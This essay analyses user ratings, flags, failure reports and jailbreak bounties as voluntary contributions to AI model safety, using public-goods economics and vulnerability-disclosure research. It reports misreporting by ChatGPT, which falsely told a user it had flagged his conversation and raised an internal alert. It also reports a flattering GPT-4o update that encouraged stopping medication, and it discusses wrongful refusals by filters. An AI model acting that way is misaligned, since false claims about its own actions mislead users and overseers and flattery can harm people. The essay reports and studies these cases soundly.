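# User feedback, jailbreak bounties and failure reports as voluntary contributions to a shared AI model's safety

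## How a user's report can change a model that everyone uses

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to answer written requests. Each is a shared model, so when its developer changes it, the change reaches everyone who uses it. Developers test their models before release, but they cannot find every fault that way, especially in uses they did not foresee. They therefore also rely on users, who rate answers, flag harmful ones, describe failures and sometimes look for weaknesses in return for a promised payment, known as a bounty. Any such feedback that a user chooses to send is a contribution to the model's safety.

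Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller a small child can take, and the answer gives a dose several times too high. The parent checks the packet, sees the mistake and gives the right amount. Reporting the answer would take about two minutes. The parent's child is already safe, so the report would mostly protect other families who ask the same model the same question and don't check the packet.

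The parent has found a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys AI reporting systems and proposes a new one, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, such as a child taking the overdose. The parent found the flaw by asking an ordinary question, but some people search for flaws on purpose. Red teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should block.

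For a report of a wrong dose to change the model, a user must notice the error and send the report, and the developer must triage it, reproduce the fault, repair it and release the fix. The process can fail at any step. Many errors are never reported because the user doesn't see that anything is wrong, and a wrong dose in fluent prose looks like a normal answer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually full account of user complaints that did lead to repairs, although they concerned the quality of Claude's answers and not its safety. One bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, which anybody would notice. Another sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration, which simply made the answers worse. Anthropic removed the stray characters after eight days and corrected the misrouting after thirty. The misrouting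 was harder to notice, but that may not be why it took longer to fix, since it at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model.

### What a user can send

Contributions fall into four kinds, which differ in what they ask of the sender and in how much the developer can learn from them.

| Contribution | Cost to the sender | What the developer learns | Route to a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback rating: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers | A click or two | That one user liked or disliked an answer, often without the reason | Staff pool it with many others to compare versions of the model or to train a new one |
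| Flag: a mark on an answer or conversation as harmful or wrong | A few more clicks, and some loss of privacy | Where the problem is and roughly what sort | Reviewers look at the conversation and decide whether to act |
| Failure report: a written account of a flaw or harm | Minutes of writing, or much longer if the form is demanding | What happened, in which product and with what result | Staff sort it, then try to produce the failure again |
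| Bounty submission: a report that seeks a promised payment | Deliberate searching and a careful write-up, with no certainty of being paid | A weakness that a skilled tester can trigger, with the steps to repeat it | Staff repeat the steps, judge whether the report qualifies and pass the flaw on for repair |

In the products, ratings and flags usually start from the same button. According to OpenAI's help page, a ChatGPT user taps the thumbs-down under an answer, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Reporting in Claude also begins with the thumbs-down, according to Anthropic's *Report a Concern* (2026). Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes a "Bad response" button with an optional reason, "Offensive / Unsafe". The difference between a rating and a flag can therefore be a single menu choice, and a user who taps only the thumbs-down leaves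 the developer to work out whether the answer was dangerous or just boring.

xAI (2025) similarly invited users to rate Grok's answers and give a reason, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists a flag icon for reporting offensive or inaccurate content. SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) now offers Grok, according to its *Terms of Service* (2026). Meta has a form for reporting a source or link that Meta AI used in an answer, and separate instructions for reporting posted prompts and the replies to them.

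Most of these companies also take reports outside the chat window. OpenAI has a public web form for conversations, individual responses, forum posts and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT). People can report a shared conversation without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. Google requires a login both to rate an answer and to use its "Report a problem" form, and has another option for legal complaints. The French developer Mistral AI asks for a category, a description and the web address of the content. Anthropic takes safety reports by email, and its *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* asks senders for enough detail to replicate the issue. It has a separate form for jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats and are universal, meaning they work across a wide range of forbidden requests.

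Besides taking two minutes, sending feedback can let the company review, keep or train on the conversation. Google attaches the conversation to the feedback, has trained staff review it and keeps reviewed material for up to three years. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years after a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, removes the link to the user's identity before using it, and may train models on it. xAI could train on feedback even when the user had opted out of training in general. A parent who has just typed in a child's weight and symptoms might reasonably hesitate to send feedback.

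Some people who want to report a flaw never find out where to do so. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, only three of which allowed anonymous reports, and consulted 49 experts. Many of the flaw researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing options, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This finding applies only partly to ordinary users, who have a button under every answer and don't need a specialist channel. They still have to know that the button is the way to reach the developer.

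Allan Brooks, a Canadian ChatGPT user, tried to report the chatbot's behaviour to OpenAI through the chat itself. Long conversations with ChatGPT had left him shaken and worried about his mental health, and he wanted OpenAI to fix the behaviour for other users, according to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the chats. Fortune (2025) reported Adler's finding that ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely claimed to have flagged the conversation to OpenAI. When Brooks asked for proof, Futurism reported, the chatbot also claimed that there had been an automatic internal alert. His messages in the chat did not send the report he believed he was making.

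### From the inbox to a repaired model

The developer triages the reports that arrive, sorting them by validity, severity and duplication. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which the European Union's law on online services requires, describes the possible outcomes for reports of content violations. Reviewers may find a violation, sometimes in a different category from the one the sender chose, or find none and close the report without further action.

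A user who reports a harmful answer may hear nothing back, whether or not the report leads to a change. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Ireland and used OpenAI's web form to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. Two weeks later they had received one reply, which did not identify the report it answered, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and used one account, and all 20 answers came from two conversations, so reviewers could have grouped the reports. It also measured only replies, not whether OpenAI fixed anything. Without a reply, though, a user deciding whether to report again has little way to tell if the first report was ignored.

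Triage is also hard because complaints come in constantly. When users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August because the reports had continued and become more frequent.

Next the developer has to reproduce the failure, both to find the cause and to check later that the repair works. This is hard with language models because the software picks each next word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same question may get a correct dose on the second try. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached it through a website, an app or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.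 But each extra question gives the sender another reason to give up. The forms in the survey ranged from seven fields, on OpenAI's form for bounty submissions, to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, which collects reports of attacks on AI systems.

During Anthropic's 2025 investigation, one bug came and went with unrelated conditions, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not sent in as feedback. A thumbs-down therefore lets engineers see the conversation as well as the user's opinion of it. Complaints on social media don't provide that access, and Anthropic had noticed them increasing but could not connect them to particular changes in its systems.

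In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks about widely differing symptoms. Their complaints were accurate but did not point to one cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes them to three unrelated product changes, each of which affected a different share of the traffic on its own schedule. Anthropic announced in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it had resolved all three by 20 April.

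Once engineers understand a flaw, the most thorough repair is to retrain the model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals that can include user ratings score them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A filter is quicker because it blocks certain requests, answers or sources without changing the model. For example, OpenAI may filter web domains that users have reported so that ChatGPT stops relying on them.

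Developers can also go back to an older version, as OpenAI did within days when an April 2025 update made its GPT-4o model too flattering. This works only if the older version didn't have the flaw, so it can't fix a model that has been giving the wrong dose since its first release. When a good earlier version exists, engineers can return to it without fully understanding the fault. Anthropic could not reproduce one of its bugs on its Sonnet 4 model, but reversed the suspected change on that model as a precaution.

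Releasing a fix also takes time. Anthropic began deploying its correction for the misrouted requests on 4 September 2025 and finished on its own platform and Google's cloud service on 16 September, and on Amazon's on 18 September. Other companies' models may still need the same fix. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even where their models could plausibly have the same weakness, so if a rival chatbot gives the same wrong dose, somebody will have to report it again.

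### Who gains from the two minutes

A repair of this kind resembles what economists call a public good, a benefit that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from anyone. A street lamp is a common example. When it fails, one resident takes ten minutes to report it to the council, and the repaired lamp lights the street for everyone, including the neighbours who left the report to somebody else. Those neighbours are free riding, which means they benefit from a public good while leaving the work of providing it to others. If every resident waits for another to report the lamp, it doesn't get repaired.

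The gap between the reporter's gain and everyone's gain is far larger for a shared model. ChatGPT's search features alone had about 185.6 million average monthly users in the European Union in the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Suppose that correcting a flaw is worth, on average, a hundredth of a second of each user's time, since hardly any of them will ever meet it, and that one report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing the correction about. An average user who sends the report then has an expected gain of a hundred-thousandth of a second, and the report takes two minutes to send. The expected gain to all 185.6 million users is about 31 minutes. The hundredth of a second and the one-in-a-thousand chance are invented, but whatever their values, the ratio between the two gains is the number of users. The parent with the packet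 in hand may gain even less than the average user, having already learned not to trust the model on doses.

By that calculation, a parent who cared only about the private return would close the window without sending a report. But people do send reports, and Brooks tried to send one for the sake of strangers, so self-interest can't fully explain their behavior. It is unclear whether users send fewer reports than would be best for them as a group and, if they do, whether the cause is free riding or something more mundane, such as a reporting form that is hard to find. The answer also affects what developers can expect from paying for reports, or from promising not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith.

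## In what sense a user's report is a public good

The comparison between a repaired model and a repaired street lamp rests on four premises:

- A repair to a shared model reaches everyone who uses it.
- One user's protection takes nothing away from another's.
- The developer can't readily keep the protection from people who never sent a report.
- A report makes the repair more likely.

If all four hold, a user who sends a report helps supply a public good. The middle two make up the economic definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Paul Samuelson set out the first, now called non-rivalry, in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added the second, non-excludability, in 1959. Economists now usually require both. A grain of rice has neither, while a film in a half-empty cinema is non-rival but excludable, which makes it a "club good". Under the definition in *AI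 Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a good can be public even if excluding people is possible, as long as it would be prohibitively costly or impractical.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to hold AI training data, applies both tests to the safety of AI systems and concludes that it is a public good. People can benefit from a safe system without paying, and any number of them can benefit. That seems right for safety in general, but individual repairs are harder to classify.

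### Repairs that only some people get

The chatbot itself is closer to a club good, since the developer can charge for it, limit its use or close an account. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) calls large language models "quasi-public goods" for similar reasons. But a good can have an entry requirement and still be public. A lighthouse helps only people who have a boat, which is a bit like needing a free account to use a chatbot. The philosopher Angela Kallhoff, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, still counts the lighthouse as a public good because nobody has drawn up a list of permitted beneficiaries.

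A developer could correct the painkiller dose only in the version it sells to paying or business customers. This would be technically easy, because companies already run several versions of a model at once. The repair would then be a club good, since free users would still get the wrong dose. But it would exclude people for not paying, whether or not they had reported the error. A subscriber who had never reported anything would get the right dose, while the parent who reported the error from a free account would not. Each subscriber could still leave the reporting to somebody else. To exclude people who don't report, the developer would have to record who had reported each flaw and knowingly give everyone else the wrong dose.

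Business customers can benefit from feedback without giving any. OpenAI does not train on their content by default but may use any feedback they choose to send, according to ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. A company can therefore buy a model improved by other people's ratings while telling its own staff never to use the thumbs-down button.

Selling a repair makes even less sense when the flaw is a jailbreak. If the developer blocks it only for subscribers, attackers will use free accounts, and the subscribers' version won't protect the attackers' victims. A repair also fails to reach everyone when the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because people who run their own copies keep the flaw until they choose to replace those copies.

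The repair meets the test of non-rivalry more easily, since the ten-millionth parent to ask gets the same corrected dose as the first. The work leading up to the repair is rival, though, because an engineer who spends an afternoon reproducing one failure can't spend it on another. A vague or mistaken report therefore delays other people's reports.

### Who loses, and who gains without using the model

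A good can pass both tests even if some people don't want it. A repaired street lamp, for example, may shine into somebody's bedroom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can't opt out of a public good once it exists, and that a playground may be a "public bad" for residents who have no use for it.

Feedback about taste is a mild case of this difficulty. If a user marks an answer down for being too formal and the developer trains the model to be chattier, everyone gets the chattier model, including those who liked it as it was. The change is non-rival and hard to avoid, but only some users are better off. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries who rated conversations with 21 language models. The rankings varied with individual taste and context, and the averages obscured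 the preferences of minority groups. A developer could instead apply the preference only to that user's account, in which case the feedback produces a private good. The section on ratings discusses how much feedback applies to all users.

A safety filter can impose heavier losses. Suppose a report about a jailbreak leads the developer to block a class of questions about viruses, and the filter then stops ten dangerous requests a day but wrongly refuses 5,000 from students, nurses and laboratory staff. It does more good than harm only if the benefit of stopping one dangerous request outweighs the harm of 500 wrongful refusals. A filter against help with biological weapons could easily pass that test, but one against rude jokes probably couldn't. Security engineers also face wrongful refusals, because questions about defending a system often resemble questions about breaking into it.

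On the standard economic account, a public good is worth providing when the total amount people would pay for it exceeds its cost. If a repair to the model makes some people worse off, their losses are subtracted from that total. Those people can also send reports of their own. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes a ChatGPT feedback menu that includes the option "Refused when it shouldn't have". Users' reports can therefore push the developer to tighten or loosen the same filter, and users on both sides may reasonably think they are helping.

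Some users wanted the answer that the filter now blocks, and some of those users are attackers. A plain count of preferences would include the attackers' disappointment, but most people would leave it out for moral reasons that the economic definition of a public good doesn't include. An adult who wants frank advice about a recreational drug they intend to take anyway is a harder case, because the risk is mostly their own and a refusal may send them to a worse source. I would count that loss, so "safer for everyone" overstates what many repairs do.

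Many of the people a repair protects never use the model, like the child in the painkiller example. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports from the public and looking for patterns in them. It includes these non-users in a system's "affected population", which, depending on the system, may contain loan applicants, patients whose doctor uses AI to take notes, or the loved ones of ChatGPT users.

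The public-good argument is strongest for these bystanders. A developer can charge a subscriber for a safer model, but it has no practical way to bill the possible victims of a fraud that somebody might have planned with its chatbot. Their safety is an externality, an effect on people outside the transaction, so the developer has less commercial reason to provide it. Bystanders also have no thumbs-down button and may never learn that a model was involved, so they depend on users to report for them.

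### The report before the repair

Sharing a report of a jailbreak more widely can lower safety, even though sharing the repair more widely would raise it. Any number of people can read the report without using it up, but some of them may use it for an attack. Until the developer has repaired the jailbreak, each attacker who learns of it makes other people less safe.

Whether publishing a report benefits the public depends on the flaw. If a parent posts that the model gave the wrong painkiller dose for a child, the post warns other parents before the developer has done anything, and it is of little use to an attacker. Publishing a working jailbreak warns hardly anyone, because ordinary users can't do much to protect themselves from it.

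Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to think about the cases in between. They wrote about publishing AI research, but most of their questions apply equally to a flaw report. Would attackers have found this out anyway, and do they have the skill to use it? Will publication bring in more people to work on a defence? Does a good defence exist, and how quickly can it spread? They argue that publication most helps attackers who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Using a jailbreak posted as ready-to-copy text takes almost no skill, so that group becomes large.

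Studies of software security have found that publicly disclosing a flaw speeds up both attacks and fixes. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks came earlier and spread across more targets when flaws were fully disclosed than when disclosure was more limited, although the total volume of attacks did not change. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that, at any given moment, vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix once the flaw was public.

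The usual compromise is to tell the vendor privately and publish after a deadline. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models how a public body can adjust the length of this protected period to reduce the total cost to society. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that the industry has settled on 90 days as a baseline.

When a vendor releases an update for downloaded software, the update can itself reveal the flaw to attackers, while users decide whether installing it is worth the trouble. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* analyses this as a game between vendors, users and a hacker. People who use a shared model through its developer's website have nothing to install, so a finished repair doesn't leave slow updaters exposed.

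The hard part is finishing the repair. Software patches often remove a flaw completely within weeks, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI. They give the example of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and who said the only completely effective remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. If a jailbreak exploits something equally basic in how a model works, a developer given 90 days may produce a filter that catches the known wording but misses the next variation.

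Private reporting is therefore the better default for jailbreaks, though it gives up the pressure that publicity creates. The campaigners who reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers and got one reply would have had reason to go public. Longpre and colleagues also warn that even private reports carry a risk, because a central store of reports about unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. This is one reason their own system doesn't keep the reports it passes on.

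Public complaints have worked better for flaws that attackers can't use. Before OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, users had posted examples online, including some in which the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Dai and colleagues treat these posts as informal reports. They also note that the flaw was unusually well suited to social media because it was widespread and the examples were often funny or shocking. Posts about a wrong dose that affects only children of a certain weight are unlikely to spread the same way.

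### The firm in the middle

A user's report goes to a company, which decides whether to act on it and earns money from the better product, whereas a resident's report of a broken street lamp goes to a council that exists to serve the street. Under its terms, OpenAI may use feedback "without restriction or compensation to you". Its *Europe Terms of Use* limit the use to providing, maintaining, developing and improving its services, also without payment. Anthropic's terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Feedback License Grant*, don't require users to give feedback but let the company use any they give as it chooses, without paying for it.

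Wikipedia also depends on unpaid contributors, but their edits appear on the page, where anyone can read, copy or undo them. Anyone may likewise use, modify and share open-source software, and contributors who dislike a project's direction can take the code and start their own. Chatbot users can do none of these things. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) analysed ChatGPT's feedback buttons, drawing on a survey of 526 users. They found that the design encourages quick, one-way comments from individuals and discourages discussion among users, and they argue that this reinforces the company's power over them.

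The contrast is only partial, because companies also profit from volunteers' work on open projects. McDowell and Vetter (2024), in *The Realienation of the Commons*, examine the ethics of "free" data in Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) uses "data labor" for activities that produce digital records useful for generating capital, including both volunteer projects and the traces people leave when they use a platform. But the public keeps a copy of what an open project produces, whatever companies do with theirs.

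One argument for seeing a user's feedback as unpaid work for a firm is that other people are paid to do the same job. Developers hire specialist suppliers and online workers to rank a model's answers, and a user who chooses between two answers in a chat window does much the same thing. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) warns that asking users for feedback to personalise models "risks being extractive", with volunteers working for a company's profit. Cooper and Zafiroglu paid some of their respondents the equivalent of £9 an hour to answer questions about giving feedback, a rate at which the parent's two minutes would have earned 30p.

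On this view the firm also controls what the work is for. It can ignore a report that would protect bystanders and act on one that would please subscribers. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* argues that developers have an incentive to cut corners on safety to win market share, though it concedes that this depends on how customers react to unsafe products. Some of the 13 eBay users interviewed by Frik and colleagues doubted that product teams would read feedback or fix the problems. Their review of existing forms also found that a phrase such as "your feedback will help improve the model" stresses the company's benefit more than the user's.

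The opposing view starts from the economic definition, which doesn't depend on who owns or profits from a good. If a private contractor maintains the street lamps, a resident who reports a dark one still helps everybody who walks home that night. The parent who reports a wrong dose isn't employed to do so, has no quota, and can close the window without penalty. Other families gain the most, and their benefit is just as real if the company's shareholders also gain. The company also bears most of the cost, since it has to investigate the fault, repair it and test the result.

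I think a report about a danger is better described as a contribution to a public good, and a rating that mainly makes the product more pleasant to use as unpaid work. Many contributions are both. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI used ChatGPT feedback on false answers, along with other labelled data, to help make GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5. That protected people from false information and gave OpenAI a better model to sell. Even a report about a danger does the public no good if the developer never reads it, a risk that Wikipedia editors face less. A later section discusses whether the developer owes the reporter money.

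### One flaw, several developers

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that failures may transfer from one AI system to another, so the public for a report can extend beyond one model's users and the bystanders whom that model can affect. If three chatbots give the same wrong dose, and they have 100 million, 60 million and 40 million users, a parent who tells only the largest developer can protect at most half of the 200 million. The report could help everyone exposed to the flaw, whichever company's model they use, but one company's repair protects only the people its own model reaches.

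A report sent to one of three developers would be just as useful to the other two, and their reading it would not stop the first from using it, so it is non-rival among them. The first developer can also easily withhold it by keeping it secret, whereas other ideas are hard to confine without a patent. Among developers, the report is therefore a club good with a single member, even if the resulting repair is a public good for that developer's users.

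A developer may gain by keeping reports to itself. Longpre and colleagues found little sign that developers pass reports to rivals, and suggest competition as a reason. But if every company received every report, each could leave the others to pay for finding and investigating flaws. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* describes this kind of free riding with training data that makes models safer, which is expensive to collect and would help any developer that obtained it. It proposes that a public body support the collection and publish the data. That wouldn't work for an unrepaired jailbreak, because attackers would see it too.

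When one company fixes a jailbreak, its rivals' users could be worse off for a time, because attackers who find that the jailbreak no longer works on one chatbot may try it on another. A reporter who wants to protect everyone therefore has to find out which models share the flaw and tell each developer privately. This takes much longer than reporting to one company, unless a system exists that can send one report to all of them.

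## What the theory of voluntary provision predicts about reporting

The number of contributions self-interested users would make depends on how the contributions combine. Economists call a public good a summation good if its level depends on the total of all contributions, and a best-shot good if it depends on the single best one. Thumbs-down ratings fit the summation case, because each is a small piece of evidence and a developer needs many. A failure report can fit the best-shot case, since one clear account of a wrong painkiller dose may be enough to get it corrected.

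Whether users contribute too little depends on what a repair is worth to all of them together. Hammond explains in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Samuelson used this total in his 1954 article. An engineer should make a £6,000 repair that is worth a penny to each of a million users, even though no user would pay more than a penny for it. But it is hard to find out what a repair is worth to people. In a passage quoted in *Paul Samuelson* (2017), Samuelson wrote that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", because people who pretend to care less can leave the cost to others. Chatbot users don't have to pretend, because they can say nothing, and the developer can't easily tell whether a silent user is content or saving the two minutes a report would take.

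In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of the best supply of a shared good. If he is right, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users should have an especially severe shortage of failure reports. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, quote Olson's argument, then list some large groups that seem to contradict it, including Wikipedia's editors and the 9.2 million Americans who give blood each year.

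### Ratings

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a model and asks users which answers they prefer. With only a few ratings, it may release the worse version by chance. Assume that each of n users loses s/k on average when the developer has k ratings, where s is a constant that reflects how much the choice matters. Dividing by k is reasonable because the expected squared error of the mean of k independent ratings is proportional to 1/k. A user loses c by sending a rating.

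One more rating cuts each user's loss from s/k to s/(k+1), which saves about s/k². A self-interested user sends the rating only if that saving is greater than c, so ratings stop when

s/k² = c, or k = √(s/c).

But the rating saves every user the same amount, so for the group it is worth continuing until

ns/k² = c, or k = √(ns/c).

With a million users and s/c equal to 10,000, self-interest produces 100 ratings, while the best number for the group is 100,000. If a rating takes two seconds, each user loses the equivalent of 200 seconds when there are only 100 ratings. With 100,000 ratings, that loss falls to 0.2 seconds, and the time spent rating adds an average of 0.2 seconds per user. The shortage of ratings therefore makes the average user's total loss about 500 times as large as it needs to be.

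In the formula for voluntary provision, the total that users provide does not depend on n, the number of users. Varian derives the same result in *System Reliability and Free Riding* for programmers and administrators who keep a computer system working. As more identical people join, their total voluntary effort stays constant while the best total for the group rises. This result supports Olson's argument. With 100 million users, self-interest would still produce 100 ratings, but the best number would be a million.

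That million is only 1% of the users, while the best number for the smaller model was 10% of its users. The ideal rating rate therefore falls as a model's audience grows, so a low rate is not by itself evidence of a shortage.

When people differ, Varian finds that the person who benefits most relative to the effort required does all the work and everyone else free rides. Someone else may be able to do it with less effort. A translator who depends on the chatbot might spend ten minutes comparing answers while a casual user, who could do it in five, doesn't bother.

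Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, give a more general account in which people divide their income between private spending and a public good. Their model has a single Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe its most surprising result, which is that moving income from one contributor to another leaves total contributions unchanged as long as both go on contributing, because the recipient gives more by exactly the amount the other gives less.

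Paid raters would have a similar effect in the example above. They would increase the total only if they supplied more than the 100 ratings that self-interested users would have supplied without them. If the developer hires people who supply 60 ratings, users supply 40 and the total stays at 100. If it hires people who supply 1,000, users supply none, but the developer has ten times as many ratings.

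The standard model of voluntary giving implies that the share of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the population grows, so, as Andreoni points out, it is unlikely to describe donations to National Public Radio or the American Red Cross. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) allows for people who value the act of giving as well as the total given, whether from guilt, sympathy, social pressure or the pleasure known as "warm glow". Such a person may give even when the gift makes no noticeable difference to the total.

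Suppose 1% of users get enough warm glow from rating an answer to make up for the two seconds it takes. A million users then produce 10,000 ratings, which is 100 times the self-interested number but still a tenth of the best number. With 100 million users, the same 1% produces a million ratings, which is exactly the best number. Warm-glow ratings grow in proportion to the user base, but the number needed grows only with its square root, so the proportional shortage shrinks as the model becomes more popular, which is the opposite of Olson's prediction. This result depends on the raters' errors being random. If people who enjoy rating have different tastes from everyone else, a million of their ratings will give a very precise measurement of their own tastes rather than those of users as a whole.

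### Failures that need only one report

Suppose that n parents have each noticed the wrong painkiller dose, and one report is enough to get it corrected. Each parent gains b from the correction, perhaps because they expect to ask about doses again. Reporting takes effort c, which is less than b. Each parent would report if they knew nobody else would, but would rather leave it to another parent.

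Diekmann (1985) analysed this game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. It has no dominant strategy, meaning no choice that is best whatever the others do, because a parent does better by staying silent if someone else will report and by reporting if no one else will. When the parents are alike and can't communicate, the only equilibrium in which they all behave the same way is one where each reports with the same probability p.

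To find p, compare the two choices. A parent who reports gets b − c for certain. A parent who stays silent gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 parents reports, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1). Parents will leave the decision to chance only if the two choices are equally good:

b − c = b[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)], so (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b.

The chance that all n parents stay silent is (1 − p)^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The results below assume c/b = 0.1, meaning that the burden of reporting is a tenth of what the repair is worth to each parent.

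| Parents who noticed (n) | Chance that each one reports (p) | Average number of reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.0023 | 2.3 | 0.10 |

With 1,000 parents, each has only about a 1 in 430 chance of reporting the error, but the chance that at least one does is 90%. The average number of reports hardly changes between 10 parents and 1,000, so each parent is much less likely to report in the larger group. When an average of 2.3 reports arrive independently, the chance of getting none is about 10%.

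In this equilibrium, the parents gain nothing from the presence of others who could report. Since reporting and staying silent are equally good, each parent can expect b − c, the payoff from always reporting. Diekmann makes the same point about the game in general. If the 1,000 parents could choose one parent to send the report, the average cost would be c/1,000 and the repair would be certain.

Suppose instead that the parents still can't communicate, but all use the reporting probability that is best for the group. The condition becomes (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/(nb), because the benefit of a report is now counted for all n parents. For 1,000 parents, this gives a reporting rate of 0.92%, or about nine reports, and the chance that no one reports falls from one in ten to one in ten thousand.

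The amount of underreporting therefore depends on the benchmark. About 998 reports are missing compared with the number of parents who noticed the error, but only about seven compared with the number that would be best for the parents together. The shortfall of seven is the one that matters for safety, and even with those seven added, more than 99% of the parents should not report.

The calculation assumes that parents know how many others have noticed the wrong dose. In practice they are likely to guess, and they may guess too high because they know that chatbots have a huge number of users. If only ten parents have seen the wrong dose but each believes that 1,000 have, each reports with probability 0.0023, and the chance that nobody reports is 98%. This mistake would most reduce the reporting of rare flaws, such as a dose that is wrong only for children of a certain weight.

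Communication would help people decide whether to volunteer. According to Diekmann, the volunteer's dilemma has a definite answer to what a rational player should do only if players can communicate freely. A driver who sees that someone has already stopped beside a fallen tree can drive on. Chatbot users who report a problem from a private chat can't see whether anyone else has reported it, although they can sometimes find a complaint online.

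Laboratory experiments support part of the theory. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted and found more free riding for best-shot goods than for summation goods. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts, but the predicted rise in the chance of having no volunteer did not appear. The table's 10% chance that nobody reports may therefore be too pessimistic for people who have b > c and know the rules.

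### Users who would gain too little, and users who enjoy helping

If b is less than c for every user, no purely self-interested user reports the flaw, however few people have noticed it. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, but it costs 150 to build. Neither would build it alone, even if certain that the other would do nothing. This isn't a volunteer's dilemma, because not contributing is each person's best choice whatever the other does.

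Many chatbot users are probably in this position. In the invented example from the opening section, reporting took two minutes and gave the average user an expected gain of a hundred-thousandth of a second, so c was 12 million times b. Such a user, if selfish, would not report the flaw even after learning that nobody else had.

Concern for strangers can reverse the result. The same report had an expected value of about 31 minutes to all users together, so somebody who values a stranger's minute about a fifteenth as much as their own would find the two minutes worthwhile. The benefit b now includes other people's gains, so each altruist has more reason to report as the number of users grows. But this kind of altruist only wants the flaw repaired and is just as happy if somebody else reports it, so the volunteer's dilemma returns.

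Bergstrom and colleagues designed an experiment to separate people who only want someone to be helped from people who want to be the one who helps. In groups of two to eight, everyone except one unlucky member received $10. Any of the others could give up $1 or $4 so that the unlucky member got the rest of a $10 bonus. Participants had 30 seconds to decide, and only one volunteer would pay. Someone who only wanted the unlucky member to be helped would do best to wait until the last moment, in case another person volunteered first.

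In the experiment, between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered as soon as they could, depending on the cost and on whether the experimenters would name the person who paid. That share did not depend significantly on group size, but other participants were less willing to help in larger groups. When helping cost $4, about 40% refused if they were the only person who could help, and about 60% if there were three or more. The experiment thus found free riding, along with a sizeable minority who didn't free ride.

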